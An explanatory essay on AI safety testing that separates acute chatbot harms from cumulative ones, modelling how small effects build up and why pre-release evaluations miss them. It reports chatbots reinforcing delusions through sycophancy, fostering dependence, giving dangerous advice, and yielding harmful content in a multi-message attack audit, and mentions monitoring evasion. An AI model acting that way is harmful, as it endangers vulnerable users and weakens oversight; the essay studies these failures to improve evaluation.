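# Cumulative harms and acute incidents in AI safety testing

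## Two kinds of harm from AI systems

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which run on large language models (programs that generate text in reply to text), can harm the people who use them. Some of this harm happens in a single exchange, and some builds up over weeks or months. Developers test a model's replies for harm before releasing it, and companies, regulators and public databases collect reports of specific events in which someone was harmed. Both practices are better at finding harm that happens at a definite moment than harm that builds up slowly, because with slow harm there may be no moment when anything obviously goes wrong.

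An AI system can harm a user through a single answer or gradually, over many conversations. A user might ask a chatbot whether two household cleaners are safe to mix, get a wrong answer, act on it and be in hospital by evening. A student might talk to a chatbot every day, at first about coursework, then about friends, then about what to say to a landlord. The advice is sensible and nobody reading the transcripts would object to it, but after six months the student takes every decision to the chatbot first and feels unable to make one without it. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses a very similar student to illustrate "interaction harms".

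The poisoning is an acute incident, a harm that someone can trace to one interaction or one dated event. The student's condition, if it is a harm at all, is a cumulative-exposure harm, which depends on repeated use and would not follow from any single interaction.

### A working test

The two kinds of harm differ in whether the harm would remain if one interaction had not happened and the rest of the person's use had stayed the same. The poisoning would not have occurred without the answer about cleaners, but removing any one of the student's conversations would have changed little.

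The test leaves everything else in place because the student's later conversations would not have happened without the first. If it didn't, a harmless question about an essay would count as the cause of six months of reliance.

Deleting one interaction to see whether the harm remains can mistake repeated harm for cumulative harm. Suppose a chatbot gives someone the same dangerous answer on five different days. The harm remains if one answer is deleted, but it isn't cumulative, because any one of the five was enough to cause it. The test should therefore also be run in reverse, by keeping one interaction and deleting the rest. The person who received the dangerous answer is still in danger, while the student is left with one piece of reasonable advice, which does no harm alone. In a clear case of cumulative harm, the harm remains when any single interaction is deleted and disappears when only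 one is kept.

Some cases will be unclear near a threshold, where one more conversation is enough to cause harm. Asking whether the harm would have happened without a particular conversation is also a thought experiment, since nobody can rerun half a year of a person's life with one day removed. Researchers have to compare groups of people instead.

### Delayed harm

Harm that shows up late can be mistaken for cumulative harm. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a medical case report, describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, while the normal maximum is 7.3 mg. For three months he had been replacing table salt with sodium bromide, after consulting ChatGPT about how to cut chloride out of his diet.

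Bromide builds up in the body with long exposure, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*. The chatbot's part, as far as anyone can tell, was one piece of bad information, without which the man would probably have gone on eating salt. The case is therefore an acute incident, even though the harm took three months to appear.

The details are uncertain because the doctors never saw the man's conversation log. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT a similar question, its reply mentioned bromide and gave no specific health warning, which makes his account plausible. If he had gone back every week and been reassured each time, the case would look more like cumulative harm.

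### Very long conversations

Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks in 2025 talking to ChatGPT about a mathematical formula that he came to believe had limitless potential. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that the exchange took 300 hours and ran to more than a million words. It seems unlikely that any single reply produced the delusion by itself. Harm can therefore accumulate within one conversation as well as across many, and the two need to be distinguished because their causes partly differ.

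In a long conversation, the model's behaviour can shift along with the user's because earlier messages feed into each new reply. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safety features can degrade as a chat gets longer. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the Brooks transcript, suggested nudging users to end long sessions and start new ones. That could remove much of what had built up on the model's side, but it would do little for the student, who would still have the habit of asking.

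In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent fifteen models the same 30 messages, one a day, from an imaginary user who slides from odd experiences into psychotic ideas. The script was fixed, so replies could not change the user's condition, and the results describe only the models' behavior. Four models never treated the situation as clinical. Claude Opus 3 and DeepSeek-V3 mentioned professional help on day 3 and never again. A grader who saw only day 3 would have given both models credit for it.

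*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes the same kind of problem in conversations with simulated users who have psychiatric vulnerabilities, where the harm emerges over the exchange and filters that check one response at a time mostly miss it.

The boundary is not clear, and Brooks's case falls on it. A session is one uninterrupted conversation between a user and a system. His 300 hours in 21 days average more than 14 hours a day, which still leaves time for sleep, so what looks like one conversation was many sessions in a single thread. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) argues that harms from one reply, from a run of replies and from long-term use differ in kind, not just in duration. It describes long-term harms as changing how a person feels and judges in general, often without the person noticing. That seems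 right for the extremes, but the paper's summary table puts multi-turn and long-term harms in the same column.

Elapsed time matters even when the words are the same. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a user who shows ten signs of poor mental health. If all ten appear in one sitting, the user may be curious about the subject, but the same number spread over ten weekly sessions may point to a persistent and more serious problem, even though the amount of text is about equal.

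Developers have begun to work on part of this problem. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) distinguishes risk that emerges within one conversation from risk that emerges across several. For the latter, it introduces short notes that carry safety-relevant facts forward for a limited time. The work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others. The notes help detect an acute danger when its warning signs are spread across several chats, which is a different task from noticing that a user has slowly changed.

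### A death at the end of a trajectory

The hardest cases involve both cumulative harm and an acute incident. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) summarizes the complaint, which alleges that Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was spending nearly four hours a day on it by March. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged two or three of his messages a week for self-harm content in December, and more than twenty a week by April. The complaint alleges that the product both fostered a psychological dependence and gave him specific, dangerous answers.

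The two definitions concern causes, so the fact that a suicide has a clear date does not by itself make this case an acute incident. If the allegations are true, the case contains at least two harms. The dependence was cumulative, since it was already present weeks before the death and deleting any one message would not have removed it. The dangerous answers were acute, since each can be found in the log and judged separately. The death may have needed both, in which case preventing either might have prevented it.

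Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, treat incidents and trajectories as two ways of examining risk. A trajectory is the course of a person's interactions, and of the changes in that person, over many sessions, and it may contain recognisable incidents. Other families' accounts also combine the two. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve users' well-being, reports that families describe weeks of growing reliance, withdrawal and lost sleep, sometimes ending in an emergency, and rarely describe a single catastrophic reply.

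### Ten effects that take time

Mitchell and colleagues give the fullest list of effects that might build up. They define longitudinal effects as those that get stronger the longer a person uses a system, or that appear only after a while. They sort ten such effects into four groups and state what makes each one longitudinal.

| Group | Effect | What happens to the user | Why it takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
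| Socio-affective | Parasocial attachment | Bonds with the system as if with a person | The system retains past conversations, so exchanges become more personal |
| Socio-affective | Emotional dependence and social displacement | Leans on the system in ways that get in the way of human relationships | Social habits shift only under sustained use |
| Cognitive | Offloading and deskilling | Hands over reasoning and memory, and loses the skill | Skills fade from lack of practice, which no single session reveals |
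| Cognitive | Over-reliance and miscalibrated trust | Defers to the system and overrates it | Judgement slips as use becomes habit |
| Epistemic | Delusional reinforcement | Becomes more fixed in a distorted belief | Risk climbs as context piles up; a brief exchange on the same subject goes safely |
| Epistemic | Ideological convergence | Political or moral views move, possibly across a population | Tiny shifts compound over many sessions |
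| Epistemic | Distributed persuasion | Beliefs change under manipulative language | The pressure in each session is too slight for a detector to catch |
| Epistemic | Value and goal drift | Higher-level aims and preferences change | The change shows only over the months in which people themselves develop |
| Clinical | Mental-health problems | New problems appear or old ones worsen | Onset and escalation show only in the sequence |
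| Clinical | Compulsive use | Struggles to regulate use | Frequency and amount escalate |

Dependence is a desire to use a system that continues or grows even when the user's enjoyment or benefit no longer matches it. Deskilling is losing the ability to do a task unaided after relying on a tool for it. Displacement means that AI use takes the place of something else, such as time with other people. Belief drift, a gradual change in beliefs or values through repeated interaction, covers most of the epistemic harms. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm users' views whether or not this is warranted, is the most commonly suspected cause of the delusional cases.

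The definition of "longitudinal" is looser than that of cumulative-exposure harm because it includes effects that grow with time but may already exist in a weak form after one conversation. The groups also overlap, since one study of chat logs from delusional users supports both the delusion row and the mental-health row.

The evidence for the ten effects is uneven. The taxonomy cites one study for distributed persuasion, and elsewhere in the same paper Mitchell and colleagues list that study among those that looked at manipulation within a single session. Part of the support for deskilling comes from research on satellite navigation. The table is best read as a list of effects that could plausibly build up, each with a stated reason why a short test would miss it, and not as evidence of how often or how much they build up.

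### Trajectory neglect

Li and colleagues call the tendency to overlook such effects trajectory neglect, which they define as "the underestimation of harms that depend on histories of AI use or deployment". It happens when safety work prioritizes vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs or identifiable incidents. The mistake they describe is to sample a system's outputs, find nothing unacceptable, and conclude that the system is safe for sustained use. Longer samples don't correct this mistake if testers still grade only the final answer.

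They give three reasons why slow harm gets less attention. First, it leaves little to examine. A gradual loss of confidence produces nothing that people can copy and share, as they can with a dangerous answer. Second, its cause is hard to establish, because a person who grows lonelier while using a chatbot may be using it because they are lonely. Third, measuring it requires choosing which outcome to track, from what baseline and for how long, and output tests avoid these choices.

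One objection is that a harm no test finds and no report records may not exist. Li and colleagues rightly reply that difficulty of detection is not evidence of absence, but it isn't evidence that the harm exists either. They use social media, their main comparison, as a guide to which mechanisms to investigate, without assuming that chatbots have the same effects. Their thesis is about where safety researchers look for harms, and it doesn't establish what longer studies would find.

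They also caution that a change in a user is not in itself a harm. People ask for advice to change what they think or do. An assistant may leave someone more confident or less lonely, and studies of AI companions have found momentary drops in loneliness after use. Before calling a change harmful, assessors have to specify an adverse outcome and then examine how it relates to AI use.

Many people would worry about a student who starts consulting a chatbot before every decision, but that change by itself is no more a harm than consulting a well-informed friend. It becomes a harm if the student's unaided decisions get worse, or if the student wants to stop and can't. Someone has to choose which outcome counts as harm, defend that choice and measure the outcome.

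### Tests, reports and trials

A release test evaluates a model's safety before users get access to it. Ibrahim and colleagues describe most safety evaluations as presenting a model with individual prompts and assessing the responses. More elaborate evaluations use whole conversations, but they still usually score the model's reply rather than any effect on a user's life. For example, OpenAI's evaluations of its 2026 safety update measured how often the model gave the intended safe response in conversations that imitated high-risk situations.

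People file incident reports with a company, a regulator or a public database to record specific harmful events. The bromide case fits this format well, and its headline in the AI Incident Database gives the system, the suggestion and the hospital stay. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that lists Brooks's three weeks as a single incident, *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025), although the entry mentions the 300 hours and the 21 days.

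Researchers have to study people to find out whether using an AI system changes them, and the strongest design is the randomised trial. Participants are randomly assigned to different conditions, such as a flattering chatbot or a plainer one. Those who get the comparison condition, or no chatbot at all, form the control group. Because assignment is random, the groups should start out alike on average in age, loneliness and all other traits, including those nobody thought to measure. If the groups differ at the end by more than chance would produce, the difference in treatment caused it.

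What a trial can show depends on what the researchers randomised. Exposure is how often and for how long a person has used a system. Dose is how strongly a behaviour such as flattery is present in the system's responses. Researchers can set the dose by adjusting the model, but participants often decide their own exposure. In a four-week trial led by Cathy Fang, which Li and colleagues use as their example, the assigned conditions had no significant effect on the outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse. Heavier use may have hurt them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. The trial could not distinguish between these explanations because the researchers had not assigned the amount of use.

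The uncertainty is even greater without a control group. To know whether chatbots cause psychosis, for instance, researchers would need the background rate, meaning how often psychosis occurs among comparable people who don't use them. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) therefore uses the term "AI-associated psychosis", which describes the two occurring together without implying a cause.

Trials usually report their results as an effect size in standard deviations (SD), the difference between the groups divided by the ordinary spread of scores between people:

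effect size = (average of the treated group − average of the control group) / SD

Suppose scores on a loneliness questionnaire have a standard deviation (SD) of 10 points, and after a month the chatbot group averages 42 and the control group 40. The effect is 2/10, or 0.2 SD. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 58th, a shift the person might well not notice. The average effect would be the same whether every user became 0.2 SD lonelier or nine in ten did not change and the tenth became 2 SD lonelier.

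## How small effects add up over repeated use

A shift of 0.2 SD is easy to miss, and one day with a chatbot probably moves most people by far less. These small effects can add up over many days if each one persists until the next day, but not if it fades overnight.

Psychologists often argue that small effects matter because they accumulate, without checking that they do. In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues looked at 48 citations of a recent article in defence of small effects. Thirty-one of them supported a claim that some effect was important, and none of the citing papers considered any argument that it might not be. Anvari and colleagues want anyone who makes such a claim to name the mechanism that would enlarge the effect and explain why other mechanisms wouldn't cancel it.

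Repeated use could cause harm through addition, thresholds, feedback or displacement, while habituation reduces it. A simple model of each shows what a study would have to look for. The daily numbers in the examples are hypothetical.

### Addition with recovery

Suppose that each day of use pushes a person by an amount b, and that each day the person also recovers a fraction d of whatever has built up so far. If S(t) is the total effect after t days, then

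S(t+1) = (1 − d)·S(t) + b

Recovery stands for everything that pulls a person back, such as other people's opinions, old habits and a night's sleep. Each day it removes a fraction d of the total effect S, so it grows as the effect grows, until it cancels the daily push b. That happens when d·S = b, so the effect levels off at b/d. For someone who starts at zero, the effect on day t is S(t) = (b/d)·(1 − (1 − d)^t).

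How far a daily push of 0.01 SD moves someone depends on how quickly they recover. Someone who recovers 2% of the accumulated effect each day has moved 0.01 SD after one day, about 0.22 after 28 days and about 0.49 after 180 days, close to the limit of 0.5. A shift of 0.5 SD would take an average person to about the 69th percentile. Someone who recovers half of the effect each day never moves more than 0.02 SD. Both people have moved 0.01 SD after the first day, so a test that stops there can't show which of them is heading for a large change.

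Even a month may be too short to estimate the effect's eventual limit. If daily recovery were 1% instead of 2%, the effect after 28 days would be about 0.25 SD instead of 0.22, a difference that is hard to detect, but the limit would be 1.0 SD instead of 0.5. Researchers can learn more about the recovery rate by measuring how quickly the effect fades after people stop. The effect would take 34 days to halve at 2% recovery a day, but only one day at 50%.

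The formula assumes that each day's effect carries over to the next. Psychologists often rely on a different argument, which Robert Abelson made in 1985 using baseball statistics. Differences in skill among major-league batters explained only about 0.3% of the variation in the result of a single turn at bat. Skill still matters over a season, because luck averages out over hundreds of turns while differences in skill persist.

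*Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term* (Berggren and Flake, 2026) shows why this argument rarely applies in psychology. Abelson measured skill by batting average, so over the long run he was predicting batting averages from themselves, which left no variation for other lasting causes to explain. Loneliness has many lasting causes. Suppose chatbot use accounts for 1% of the variation in how lonely people are on a given day, lasting differences such as temperament and family for 49%, and daily chance for 50%. Averaging over a year removes the chance variation, so chatbot use then accounts for 1 part of the remaining 50, or 2%. If most of the original 1% came from how much people happened to use the chatbot that day, that part would average out too, and the share would fall below 1%.

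Averaging makes a steady difference in loneliness easier to see, but it doesn't make anyone lonelier. Harm builds up in a person only if some of each day's effect lasts.

### Thresholds

Sometimes nothing visible happens until a reserve runs out. In the simplest version, strain builds up according to the addition formula, and the harm is whatever part of the strain exceeds a reserve R:

harm = S(t) − R when S(t) is greater than R, and zero otherwise

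The reserve might be the patience of friends, who put up with a dozen cancelled plans before they stop calling. With a daily push of 0.01 SD, recovery of 2% a day and a reserve of 0.3 SD, harm first appears on day 46. If recovery were 5% a day, the strain would level off at 0.2 SD, below the reserve, and harm would never appear. A four-week trial would show no harm in either case.

Toxicologists have seen a late effect of this kind in honeybees. Standard guidelines recommend a ten-day test for chronic toxicity in adult bees. In *Time-to-death approach to reveal chronic and cumulative toxicity of a fungicide*, Simon-Delso, San Martin and colleagues (2018) instead fed bees syrup containing the fungicide boscalid for 33 days. By day 10, nearly all the bees on the highest concentration had died, but mortality was below half in every other fungicide group and close to zero in most. By day 31,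 all the bees on all five concentrations had died, compared with just under half of those on clean syrup.

Until about day 17, a total of roughly 2.4 mg of fungicide per bee killed half of the bees, whether they ate it quickly or slowly. The lethal total then fell quite suddenly, reaching 0.76 mg by day 25. In the model's terms, the reserve itself seems to have shrunk. Simon-Delso and colleagues suggest that the fungicide had exceeded the bees' capacity to detoxify it, but the bees on clean syrup also changed their eating at about the same age, so natural ageing may explain some of the drop. The concentrations in the experiment were far above the residues in pollen, so the deaths are weak evidence about bees in the field. They do show that a test ending on day 10 can miss a large effect.

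### Feedback

With addition alone, the daily push stays the same. With feedback it grows, because the change in the person leads to more use. A lonely person might turn to a chatbot more often, and the extra use might make them lonelier. Let g be the proportional rise in daily use for each SD of change:

S(t+1) = (1 − d)·S(t) + b·(1 + g·S(t))

Collecting the terms gives the addition formula with a recovery rate of d − b·g instead of d. If b·g is smaller than d, the effect still settles, but at the higher level of b/(d − b·g). If b·g is at least d, the effect keeps growing because recovery is too slow to offset it. With a push of 0.01 SD and recovery of 2% a day, the threshold is g = 2, where a change of 1 SD triples use.

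| How use responds to 1 SD of change | Effect after 1 day | After 28 days | After 180 days | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same (g = 0) | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Doubles (g = 1) | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 1.0 |
| Quadruples (g = 3) | 0.01 | 0.32 | 5.0 | No limit |

A change of 5 SD isn't realistic, because something would stop the growth first, at the latest the number of hours in a day. The early figures are more useful. At 28 days, the runaway case is only 0.1 SD ahead of the case with no feedback, so whether the change is speeding up is a better warning sign than its size. Each week adds more than the last if the effect is running away, and less if it is going to settle. Mitchell and colleagues propose looking for such turning points in long series of conversations, using methods that clinical researchers already apply to symptoms that reinforce each other.

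Media researchers have studied loops like this for about two decades. In the reinforcing spirals model, which Michael Slater described in 2007, people choose media that suit their attitudes, the media strengthen those attitudes, and the stronger attitudes guide the next choice. Thomas, Shehata and colleagues (2021) explain in *How to Capture Reciprocal Communication Dynamics* that the spiral usually doesn't escalate. When the influences are weak, people drift back to their usual level. Stronger influences can hold media use and attitudes steady at a high level, because there is a ceiling on both. Both keep rising only in a positive feedback loop, which lasts for a limited period after a specific event or when an issue becomes prominent.

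Long (2023) argues that reinforcing spirals can explain why attitudes so often stay the same. Someone whose chatbot confirms their opinions every day may score the same at the start and end of a six-month study, even though they would have changed their mind without the confirmation. Researchers would need a comparison group that didn't get the confirmation to detect this effect.

Researchers would also need to follow changes within each person. Thomas and colleagues cite a study in which adolescents who often used several media at once had more attention problems than others. But when a particular adolescent's multitasking rose, their attention problems did not rise afterwards, nor did multitasking rise after attention problems did. Researchers who only compared heavy multitaskers with light ones could easily have mistaken the difference for a spiral. The choice of statistical model matters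 too, since Thomas and colleagues got different results when they applied six common models to the same data on adolescents.

Li and colleagues hypothesize, but have not tested, that a chatbot might create a tighter feedback loop with its user than a news feed does. They point out that a feed mostly chooses among existing items, whereas a chatbot can write a new answer to the user's latest objection. It can also use the fears and relationships that the user mentions and, if memory is on, carry them into later sessions.

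### Displacement

When an assistant replaces a useful activity, such as writing, making decisions or seeing friends, the harm comes from what the person no longer does, which doesn't appear in any transcript. An assistant that never made a mistake could do more of this harm than a mediocre one, because people would use it for more things.

For skills, a rough model is

loss = p·r·m

where r is the monthly loss without practice, m is the number of months and p is the share of practice that the assistant has replaced. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which pools results from 457 earlier reports, gives values for r. Without practice, accuracy fell by about 0.08 SD a month and speed by about 0.06. People lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after roughly 6.5 months, and half of the speed after 13. At 0.08 SD a month, someone who stops practising altogether would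 lose about 0.48 SD in half a year.

These are averages for skills that involve movement, and writing or reasoning may fade at a different rate. The timing varies a lot even among surgical skills. The review *Surgery and technical skill decay* finds no single period that applies in general. The shortest time to decay it reports is 11 weeks, for medical students on the harder keyhole-surgery tasks. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, beginners kept an estimated 76% of their gain in speed and 60% of their gain in quality after a year. A trial lasting a few weeks could end before there was any loss to measure.

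The model's assumption that half the practice means half the loss is probably too pessimistic, since a little practice may protect a skill well. In *The effect of continuous at-home training of minimally invasive surgical skills*, regular practice at home prevented the decline that appeared in a group told not to practise. Despite this instruction, most of that group warmed up on the suturing task just before their tests, and their skills had still declined. Someone who lets an assistant draft every email still reads and corrects the drafts, which may preserve part of the skill.

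### Habituation

Many effects weaken through habituation, a declining response to something that keeps happening. A user might be pleased by a chatbot's compliments in the first week and skip over them by the fourth. In the addition formula, this means b shrinks over time. If the daily push starts at 0.01 SD and weakens by 10% a day, with recovery still at 2%, the total effect peaks at about 0.07 SD around day 20 and has almost vanished by day 180.

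Anvari and colleagues list habituation among the mechanisms that can cancel a small effect. People sometimes resist an influence, such as a message they feel is steering them. Some traits also have a set point. Mood, for example, tends to return to its usual level after circumstances change, so a lasting influence has to be strong enough to move the set point.

Research on violent video games shows that an effect can fail to accumulate even when there is a plausible reason to expect it to. *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies), found smaller effects on aggression in studies with longer follow-up. That pattern is consistent with a real but short-lived effect, or with no effect at all. An earlier meta-analysis found some sign of the opposite pattern, but only with one of its two statistical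 methods. Longer follow-up also doesn't necessarily mean more play, since some players may have given up the games in the meantime.

### Elapsed time, exposure and dose

A person who has had a chatbot for six months may have used it ten times or a thousand, and it may have been blunt or flattering. Researchers therefore have to record elapsed time, exposure and dose separately, because none of them can substitute for the others.

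The same number of small effects can add up to less when they are spaced further apart, because each has longer to fade before the next. With 2% recovery a day, 28 pushes of 0.01 SD add up to 0.22 SD if they come daily, but only about 0.07 SD if they come weekly. This is consistent with Mitchell and colleagues' example of the ten warning signs, which concerns what the signs reveal about a user, not how the conversations affect that user.

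Toxicologists make similar distinctions. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *IRIS Glossary*, which the agency uses in assessing chemicals, defines an acute exposure as one lasting 24 hours or less and a chronic exposure as one that recurs over more than about 10% of a human life. For someone who lives to 80, that is more than about eight years, so nobody has yet used ChatGPT, which came out in 2022, long enough to meet the chronic definition. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2007) also distinguishes chronic toxicity, which is harm from repeated daily exposure, from cumulative toxicity, which is harm from repeated doses of a substance that builds up in the tissue or keeps acting there.

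An old rule of thumb describes how time and concentration trade off. The chemist Fritz Haber found that for poisonous gases the concentration multiplied by the time needed to kill stayed constant, so doubling the time halved the lethal concentration. Macko, Palosaari and Whelan (2021), in *Extrapolating from acute to chronic toxicity in vitro*, use a more general version:

C × t^n = constant

Here C is the concentration that produces a given effect and t is the exposure time. When n = 1, the equation is Haber's rule. When n = 0, only the concentration matters. When n is above 1, the total amount needed to do harm falls as exposure gets longer, as it did for the bees after day 17.

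The addition formula also fits this scheme. Without recovery, the effect is b × t, which is Haber's rule with the daily push in place of the concentration. Once the effect has levelled off, extra time adds nothing, and the exponent n has fallen to zero. In chemistry, too, the exponent depends on whether the effect can be undone. *Time-Cumulative Toxicity of Neonicotinoids* attributes values of 1 or more to poisons that bind permanently to their target, and values below 1 to poisons that slowly detach.

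Macko and colleagues estimated the exponent by exposing human liver cells to five chemicals and counting dead cells repeatedly over 86 hours. The lethal concentration was practically the same at 30 hours as at 86 for two chemicals, but kept falling for the other three. A fairly short experiment with many readings can therefore give a hint of long-term accumulation, although their projections to 300 days were extrapolations. A similar chatbot study would vary both the amount of flattery and the number of weeks, and test whether twice the flattery for half the time produces the same change.

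Regulators use long tests as well as short ones. OECD's *Chronic Toxicity Studies* (2018), a guideline for animal testing, calls for 28-day or 90-day tests followed by a study with daily doses, normally over 12 months, so that cumulative toxicity has time to appear. Laboratories use at least three dose levels and a control group, normally with at least 20 rodents of each sex at each level. They can add groups to test whether the damage is reversible.

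The comparison with chatbots fails in some important ways. A laboratory sets the dose of a chemical each rat gets, while people decide for themselves how much to use a chatbot, and feedback can change that decision. Even animal studies don't fully control intake, since the bees ate less when their syrup contained more fungicide. A chemical also stays the same throughout a study, whereas developers update their models, and a model with memory adapts to its user, so the flattery in month six may differ from the flattery in month one. Harm is harder to identify in chatbot users than in bees that die, because a changed opinion may be an improvement. Toxicology also has no good counterpart to displacement, in which time with a chatbot replaces time with other people.

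### Which model fits which harm

Dependence looks most like feedback combined with habituation. *Position* notes that people get used to short-term gains in well-being, so the comfort of a conversation may fade with repetition while the habit of seeking it grows. If that is right, users should report less enjoyment per session as their sessions become more frequent. Within the same person, a week of heavier use should lead to a stronger desire to use the chatbot, and then to another rise in use. Limiting people's hours should eventually weaken the desire. If it doesn't, something other than the amount of use is sustaining the desire.

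Deskilling fits displacement best. The clearest sign would be that people's scores hold steady while the assistant is available but fall when they work alone. The loss should depend on how much practice people have given up, regardless of the assistant's tone or accuracy, so people who still do some of the work themselves should lose less. It may also look like a threshold from the outside, because nobody notices the missing skill until the tool is unavailable.

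Addition with recovery is the natural starting point for belief drift, because each conversation adds a small push and everything else a person reads and hears counteracts it. The drift should be fastest at first, level off, and then fade at a measurable rate after the person stops using the model. A more slanted model should produce a higher plateau, and users who regularly hear other opinions should settle at a lower one. If the drift speeds up instead, feedback is the more likely explanation, perhaps because users have begun to ask questions that invite the answers they already believe.

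Chatbot use could affect relationships by displacing time with other people or through the content of the conversations, and the two call for different remedies. Someone who gives up evenings with friends to talk to a chatbot loses company, but someone who gives up television may not. If displacement is the cause, time with other people should fall before loneliness rises, and the chatbot's manner should make little difference as long as the hours stay the same. But a chatbot that takes the user's side in every quarrel could damage a friendship in ten minutes a day. A trial could separate the two explanations by assigning some people more hours and others a more flattering model, then checking which change affects their friendships.

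## Why tests before release do not detect slow harms

Developers test a model before release, when few people outside the company have used it and nobody has used it long enough to become dependent on it or lose a skill. Testers therefore judge the model by the text it produces. From that text, they can tell whether the model flatters people or encourages them to rely on it, but not how months of such replies would affect a user.

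### How a release test works

After withdrawing a faulty ChatGPT update in 2025, OpenAI described its approval process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Each new version went through four kinds of check. Automated tests measured skills such as maths, coding and chat. Expert staff talked to the model to get a feel for its behaviour, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly covered direct harms by malicious users and the model's answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Finally, a small number of real users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product by giving them to different people.

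A safety evaluation takes conversations as input and produces a score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, the safety report that accompanied a major new model in September 2026, describes a typical evaluation. The conversations imitate difficult examples from real ChatGPT use, and OpenAI chose cases that its existing models handled badly. In the simplest tests, the earlier messages are already written, and the model writes only the next reply.

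A grader then checks the reply against the company's policy. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, the graders are themselves language models. Suppose a user has written that ChatGPT is easier to talk to than friends are, and that they have just cancelled another dinner. A reply in which the model offers to take the friends' place would break a policy against encouraging emotional reliance. A sympathetic reply that suggests a new date for the dinner would not. The result is a single number:

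score = replies that do not break the policy / all replies graded

OpenAI compares this number with the previous model's. On every safety evaluation, GPT-6 Astra did about as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff also have to decide which tests can stop a launch. In early 2025, for example, OpenAI used its tests of deception and hallucination (false statements presented as fact) more to track progress than to block releases.

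This procedure suits acute harm. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, applied a similar one to four chatbots already on the market. They ran 420 multi-message attacks, and the chatbots produced the harmful content in full in 145 of them (35%). The rate ranged from under 2% for the most resistant system to about two-thirds for the most permissive. Instructions for an overdose are dangerous no matter who reads them, so the testers could judge the output without knowing anything about the reader.

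### What developers test now

In October 2025, OpenAI introduced a test of emotional reliance that uses deliberately difficult conversations. According to OpenAI's addendum, the score of ChatGPT's default model rose from 0.507 for the August version to 0.976 for the October version. The share of replies that broke the policy therefore fell from about half to 2.4%.

Some of the tests use long conversations. According to OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.1, its offline tests, which don't involve live users, are typically very long conversations that already contain bad replies from earlier models, and the new model has to recover from them. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also used simulated users, which are programs that respond to whatever the model writes and are meant to draw it into mistakes. Astra improved on its predecessor in all three areas the simulations cover: mental health, emotional reliance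 and self-harm. It also improved on a separate reliance test for users under 18, for whom OpenAI trains the model not to present itself as a substitute for real relationships.

OpenAI grades every reply in the simulated conversations, so a bad reply in the middle lowers the score even if the last one is fine. But the score is the share of all replies that follow the policy, and it can be high even when many conversations contain a failure. If 98% of replies are acceptable and failures are independent, a conversation with 40 replies has a 55% chance of containing at least one failure. The same score could also come from a few conversations that go wrong from beginning to end, which would be much worse for the people having them.

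*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026), a viewpoint article in a mental-health journal, discusses several similar tests by other groups and notes that newer methods tend to use five turns, where a turn is roughly one message and its reply. In August 2026, the research group Transluce published a much larger evaluation of 77 versions of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers. It used over 50,000 simulated conversations with users in crisis, containing over a million messages, or about 20 per conversation.

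| Test | Length of conversation | What the results describe |
|---|---|---|
| SIM-VAIL, an automated audit | Up to 10 turns | Risk at each turn, with simulated users who have psychiatric vulnerabilities |
| Psychosis-bench | 12 turns | Whether the model confirms delusions, helps with harm or offers safety advice |
| Anthropic's self-harm test, December 2025 | About 15 turns | Overall rate of appropriate replies |
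| Transluce, August 2026 | About 20 messages on average | 14 behaviours relevant to mental health |
| OpenAI's self-harm test, October 2025 | 40 turns | Rate of desirable replies as the conversation gets longer |

Forty turns is long for a test, but Adam Raine exchanged more than 3,000 messages with ChatGPT about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. Every test in the table uses a scripted or simulated user. Testers can make the conversation as long as they like, but they have no real person to ask about sleep or friendships the next day.

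OpenAI also takes measurements from real traffic, which it describes as signals of how common risks are in live use. These online measurements can detect changes in how people use the model. They are closer to what researchers of slow harm need, but a company can only make them once people are using the model. A count across all users also doesn't track individuals over time. If the share of conversations with signs of reliance stays at 1% for six months, the same people may have shown those signs throughout, or different people may have shown them each week.

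Effects on users also compete with other risks for attention. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the seven headline safety points OpenAI gave for the models it released that November. They cover topics such as cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and the models' ability to evade monitoring, but none covers how prolonged use affects people.

### What a reply does to a person

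Ibrahim and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, argue that most safety evaluations can't detect harms from sustained interaction. They object to three features of the tests, some of which would be easier to fix than others.

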